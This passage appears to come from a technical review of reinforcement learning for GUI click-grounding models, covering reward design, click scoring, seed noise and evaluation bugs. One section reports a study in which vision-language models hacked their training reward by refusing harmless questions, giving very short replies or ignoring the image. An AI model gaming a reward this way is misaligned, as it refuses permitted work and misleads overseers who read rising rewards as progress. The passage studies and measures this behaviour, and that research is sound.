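The spread of box sizes matters as well as the average. If half the boxes have twice the target's area and the rest have half its area, the mean log ratio of box area to target area is zero, the same as if every box were the right size. Groups in which every sample hits need to be counted separately from groups in which every sample misses. Under a graded reward, both kinds have to be identified by counting hits instead of comparing rewards.

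Comparing accuracy across target sizes is the most direct check for easy-case bias, but it needs a lot of data. Splitting ScreenSpot-Pro's 1,581 items into five size classes leaves about 316 in each. At an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error for one class is about 5.5 percentage points.

Output length is the hardest sign of reward hacking to interpret. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models reason before clicking on ScreenSpot-v2 and compared accuracy across response lengths. Longer responses were less accurate, both in the original models and in models given supervised fine-tuning on long written reasoning. None of these models had gone through the researchers' own reinforcement learning, so long responses can coincide with wrong clicks even when a model has not exploited that training's reward.

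### Newly rewarded failures

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted the individual answers that showed reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, mostly on questions about images, where the model should refuse risky questions and answer the rest. A smaller part of the study used questions about charts. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, labelled an answer as reward hacking if, for example, the answer refused a harmless request or ignored the image.

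The reward hacking rate is the share of all answers with that label after reinforcement learning. The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share among only those questions where the training reward is higher for the new answer than for the one the model gave before reinforcement learning. Suppose there are 100 test questions:

| | Reward went up | Reward did not go up | All |
|---|---|---|---|
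| Questions | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Answers labelled as hacking | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Share | 60% | 20% | 40% |

The newly rewarded failure rate is 60% and the reward hacking rate is 40%, so the gains in reward are concentrated on bad answers. A rising average reward would not show this.

Yao and colleagues found this pattern in several of their runs and conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The rate doesn't quite prove this, because it doesn't account for whether the old answer was already bad. If 12 of the 30 old answers had been bad, training would have created only 18 new failures in this column and raised the scores of 12 existing ones. Labelling both answers would show how many failures were new. Their second measure is better evidence. The judge rated the old and new answers side by side from 0 to 10, and with the simplest reward, the 2-billion-parameter model's average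 rating fell by 0.98 points while its reward rose.

That reward depends on whether the model refused and whether it should have, plus small terms for length and repetition. A second reward adds credit for using words from a reference answer. A third also gives credit for naming things in the image and deducts points for words found neither in the reference nor in a list of the image's contents. All these runs used GRPO. The table gives the reward hacking rate on clear-cut questions:

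| Parameters | Refusal only (%) | With reference answer (%) | With image keywords as well (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Larger models had fewer hacked answers, but under the simplest reward, the judge still rated the 32-billion-parameter model's new answer below its old one on 54.9% of questions. With the reference answer added, average ratings rose at every size, but 26% to 42% of individual answers still got worse.

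Yao and colleagues blame the simplest reward's incentive to refuse, but its incentive to keep replies short may have done as much damage. When all eight rollouts answer a harmless question, each earns 1.5 points for not refusing, so their ranking depends mostly on a deduction of 0.01 per word. A six-word reply scores 0.94 more than a helpful one of 100 words.

The image keywords made results slightly worse at all four sizes. Each difference is only seven to eleven answers out of 320, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single comparison. On charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a judgment by Qwen3-VL-235B, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence in a reward helps only if the check is reliable. This is plausible, but the comparison changes both the task and the check. The model that gave the reward also graded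 the final answers, so the second measure was no longer independent.

They compared algorithms in a separate stress test with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The reward was 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and normally −1 for anything else, whatever the question. GRPO ended with hacking rates of 48% to 53%. RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, ended with 67% to 68%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different clipping, ended with 67.2% in the smallest model and 45.5% in the largest. In the smallest model, GRPO was also the slowest to raise the reward, so it may have hacked less only because it was learning the exploit more slowly. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would show whether GRPO resists the exploit or only takes longer to find it.

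These percentages are weak evidence about grounding, because most of the failures involve refusals and a grounding model normally has to give coordinates. The counting method still applies well. For a model trained on the IoU reward, one can compare the share of missed clicks among all targets with the share among targets whose IoU went up. Computing both requires only the target boxes, not a judging model. The study also gives a reason to count the targets a model lost during training as well as those it gained.

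### Grading clicks by what they do

The most direct independent measure of a click is its result. Yuan and colleagues built a program that opens a web page, clicks a point and records the result, which can be a new page, a form submission, a dialog, some other visible change or no change. It blocks requests that would change data on the server, so every click starts from the same state. A click is outcome-correct if it has the same result as clicking the annotated target.

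They ran the program on Gitea, a code-hosting application, with about 1,000 clicks per page, and on Oscar, an online shop, with about 700. On Gitea, the box disagreed with the results for 17.7% of 4,970 working targets, usually because another element did the same thing. On Oscar, it disagreed for 31.2% of 1,224 targets. For example, a product's picture and its name often open the same page.

Next, they executed the clicks of three strong grounding models on 3,586 Gitea items and 1,147 Oscar items. The last column shows how many clicks outside the target box produced the correct outcome.

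| Model and application | Correct by box (%) | Correct by outcome (%) | Rejected clicks that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B, Gitea | 82.3 | 84.3 | 20.5 |
| GTA1-7B, Gitea | 81.1 | 83.2 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Gitea | 79.7 | 81.9 | 17.6 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B, Oscar | 91.3 | 93.0 | 34.0 |
| GTA1-7B, Oscar | 90.1 | 92.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Oscar | 90.3 | 92.3 | 29.7 |

These are the shares of about one in five and one in three mentioned earlier. The net rise in accuracy probably understates the effect a little. On Gitea, the recovered clicks make up 3.6% to 3.8% of all items, but accuracy rose by only about two points because a few clicks inside the box did not produce the expected result.

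The instructions in this test named the element's text, as in "Click the link '1.25.0'", which fits every copy of a link. A language model therefore rewrote them as tasks, such as going to the admin configuration page. Box accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points, but the share of rejected clicks that were correct stayed at 14.3% on Gitea and 34.8% on Oscar, so the effect doesn't depend on the wording.

ScreenSpot-v2 consists of still images, so clicks on them cannot be executed. Yuan and colleagues instead collected the rejected clicks of 11 models and judged a random sample of 360 by eye, without seeing which model had made them. They judged 22 correct (6.4% of the decided cases) and 321 wrong, and could not decide on 17. The share judged correct was 14.4% on web screenshots and about 1% on mobile and desktop screenshots, where a control more often has only one place to click. Two independent reviewers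 checked 60 of the cases and agreed with each other on all but one.

Clicks that box scoring rejects are more likely to be correct when they come from strong models. Of the rejected clicks made by at least one of the three strong models, 20.6% were correct, compared with 2.9% of those made only by the 3-billion-parameter models. Correcting for these wrong rejections raises a model's ScreenSpot-v2 score by an estimated 0.2 to 1.8 points. GTA1-7B gains the most, rising from 93.4% to 95.2%, and its gap to UI-Venus-1.5-8B narrows from 2.9 points to 1.7. The corrections for individual models are rough, since GTA1-7B's is based on 30 decided clicks, of which eight were correct.

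Because of this undercount, a model can get better at doing what the user asked while its benchmark score stays the same. This can mislead someone looking for reward hacking, although it is a different problem.

### GUI-Libra and rewards for equivalent clicks

Yang and colleagues argue that the missing credit also harms training, because it penalizes some valid actions. They call a reward partially verifiable if a 1 reliably means the action was valid, while a 0 can mean either that the action was wrong or that it was valid but the annotator chose a different one.

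Their main concern is agents that carry out tasks of many steps. Developers often test such an agent by checking how often it picks the same action as a human demonstration. Under some assumptions, Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on its real success rate $J$:

$$J \geq 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta)$$

$H$ is the maximum number of steps, and $M$, the matching score, is the share of steps on which the agent matches the demonstration. $\eta$ is the share on which it picks a different valid action. $C$ is 1 if the agent encounters the same screens as the demonstrator and larger if it strays from them. The bound can differ between agents with the same matching score. Suppose two agents both have $H = 10$, $C = 1$ and a matching score of 80%. If the first picks a different valid action on 19% of the steps, the bound guarantees a success rate of at least 90%. If the second does so on only 5%,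 the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

GUI-Libra's remedy has two parts. A KL penalty limits $C$ and also how far the model can move away from the demonstrated actions. The second part shrinks negative advantages by the factor

$$\lambda = \min(\lambda_0 + \kappa\,\hat{p},\ 1)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of hits in the group. With $\lambda_0 = \kappa = 0.5$ and two hits among eight rollouts, the factor is 0.625, so each miss gets −0.36 instead of −0.58. With six hits it is 0.875. The idea is that a miss is more likely to be a real mistake if the model usually picks the demonstrated action. But a low hit rate can also mean that the model is simply bad at the example, and then the method weakens a correction it needs.

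GUI-Libra-8B completed 42.6% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a test on a live phone system, compared with 30.4% for its base model. That gain also reflects new training data and a modified form of supervised fine-tuning.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the same ambiguity harms single clicks. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Gitea items with the box reward, with an outcome reward that also accepts equivalent elements, and with GUI-Libra's changes to the box reward. Each version ran with three random seeds. The table shows average accuracy in percent:

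| Training | Gitea, new layouts, by outcome | Oscar, by outcome | ScreenSpot-v2, by box | Mind2Web, by box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 91.0 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| Box reward | 85.2 | 89.6 | 80.5 | 86.5 |
| Outcome reward | 85.0 | 89.7 | 80.4 | 86.7 |
| GUI-Libra | 84.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 | 86.7 |

The three versions differ by at most half a point on any test, and none is consistently ahead. The outcome reward had little room to improve the model, because the untrained model already reached the right result on 92% of the held-out Gitea items that had several interchangeable copies of the target.

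By the basic test, the box reward did well on Gitea, where actual results improved by almost seven points on layouts the model had never seen. On Oscar, which was new to the models, all three trained versions scored slightly below the untrained model. The version trained with the outcome reward showed the same drop, so it looks like a failure to transfer rather than an exploit of the box reward.

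This doesn't refute GUI-Libra's argument about longer tasks. Yang and colleagues did not publish their values for $\lambda_0$ and $\kappa$, so Yuan and colleagues had to choose their own. An agent in the middle of a long task also tends to have more valid options, such as searching for a product or browsing to it, than one that only has to click a named link.

### How far accuracy moves by chance

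The same experiment shows how easily a single run can mislead. These are the ScreenSpot-v2 scores for each seed:

| Seed | Box reward (%) | Outcome reward (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 79.95 | 81.37 | +1.42 |
| 43 | 81.29 | 81.05 | −0.24 |
| 44 | 80.19 | 78.77 | −1.42 |
| Average | 80.5 | 80.4 | −0.08 |

Changing the seed moved the score by up to 1.3 points with the box reward and 2.6 with the outcome reward. In a standard significance test, the outcome reward looks better with seed 42 alone (p = 0.03), and the box reward looks better with seed 44 alone (p = 0.02). Both results are correct for the two models compared, but they don't show whether the same reward would do better in another run.

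Even three seeds leave a lot of uncertainty. The differences in the table have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is roughly ±3.5 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one point would require at least about 16 pairs of runs. Yuan and colleagues recommend three seeds and a confidence interval. Their claim that these turn a one-point margin into evidence is too optimistic for their own ScreenSpot-v2 results.

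The choice of test items adds a second kind of noise. Only one of GTA1-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B is right on about 102 of the 1,272 items in ScreenSpot-v2. GTA1-7B gets 53 of these right and Qwen3-VL-8B gets 49. GTA1-7B's lead of 0.31 points has a 95% interval from −1.26 to +1.81. For the three strong models, such intervals extend 1.26 to 1.54 points to either side.

Reported leads are often no larger than 1.42 points, the size of the effect that reversed between seeds 42 and 44. Yuan and colleagues collected 29 recent papers with ScreenSpot-v2 results and found 58 comparisons between a new model and the best earlier one of the same size. The median gap was 1.15 points. The new model was ahead in 38 cases, and in 21 of these its lead was at most 1.42 points. None of the 29 papers reported how much its results varied between runs. The median gain over the untrained base model was 4.0 points, so most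 of the progress from training is probably real.

Ablations, which remove or change one part of a method, had a median effect of 1.2 points. An effect of that size is too small to show that the part helps if each version was run only once. This applies to GUI-G1's size weights, but not to the much larger drops in score that *GTA1* reports after adding an IoU reward. A gain on several test sets is somewhat more convincing, but less than it seems if all the scores come from the same trained model, because a lucky run can do well on all of them.

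Noise varies with the set-up, so the noise measured in one experiment is only a rough guide to the noise in another. The seed effects above come from a small model and a short training run, and the same models varied by less than a point on Mind2Web and on new Gitea layouts. In the medical study by Dukre and colleagues, average IoU had a standard deviation of only 0.08 points across three seeds, though after just 50 training steps.

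Using more seeds and test items reduces noise but doesn't remove bias in the scoring rule. If box scoring counts a model's correct clicks as errors, it will do so in every run. Reward hacking should also reappear when researchers repeat the training with different seeds, since it comes from the reward.

### Random rewards as a control

A model's score can change during training even if the reward contains no information. Tang and colleagues measured this for GUI-G² by replacing the reward with random numbers. In one run, each rollout received a random value between 0 and 1, and in the other it received either 0 or 1 by coin flip. Over 3,000 steps, accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 fell from 90.6% to 87.9% in the first run and from 88.6% to 84.5% in the second.

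Earlier work on language models found that random rewards can sometimes improve results, which would cast doubt on any gain from a real reward. Random rewards did not improve results here, so the 93.3% the model reached with the Gaussian reward can't be a side effect of training itself.

Tang and colleagues argue that the coin flips did more harm because a reward of 0 provides no signal and interrupts learning. This doesn't fit how GRPO works, because a 0 gets a negative advantage whenever another rollout in the group earns a 1. With eight coin flips, all the rewards match in only one group out of 128 on average. The difference between the two runs could just as well be chance, since each setup seems to have been run only once.

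The untrained model scored 88.8% in the paper's main comparison, 1.8 points below the first reading under uniform random rewards. Unless the evaluation differed, reporting the best checkpoint of that run would have shown a gain from pure noise that was larger than the median lead in the literature. Choosing the checkpoint on separate data avoids this.

### A loss that came from the image settings

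The opposite mistake is to blame the reward for a fault in the evaluation. When Dukre and colleagues first added GRPO to their medical grounding model, its scores on the development set dropped by three to five points. A drop in accuracy after training on an IoU reward looks like reward hacking, and their task was varied enough that many explanations would have seemed plausible.

The cause was a settings file that the program had saved with the trained model. The file set a lower maximum image resolution, so the new model received smaller images than the old one. Dukre and colleagues established this by running the save-and-reload procedure with a learning rate of zero, which leaves the model unchanged. The unchanged model also showed an apparent loss with the new settings file, but with the original file it reproduced all 1,385 of its earlier predictions exactly.

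After the resolution was corrected, GRPO had almost no effect on average IoU. Only the task of matching a structure across views improved consistently, by 4.4 points over three seeds, but it had just 59 development examples. A version with a different reward and a more even mix of tasks gained 0.36 points, but that gain disappeared when the prompt format changed.

The number of prompts processed at once may have affected the scores. The supervised model had 86.1% of its boxes above an IoU of 0.5 with eight prompts at a time, and 85.6% with one at a time. That difference is about twice GRPO's average gain on the same measure.

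A resolution error is especially misleading in studies of easy-case bias because it mainly lowers accuracy on small targets, the same pattern one would expect from training that neglects hard examples. The zero-learning-rate control rules out such an error with one extra evaluation.

Yuan and colleagues used a similar safeguard in their click tests. Before trusting a set of results, they checked that clicks on the exact centres of the target boxes still produced the same result as before. In one run, 52% of these reference clicks produced a different result because the browser's login had expired. They discarded the run, logged in again and repeated it, and the figure fell to 1.8%.
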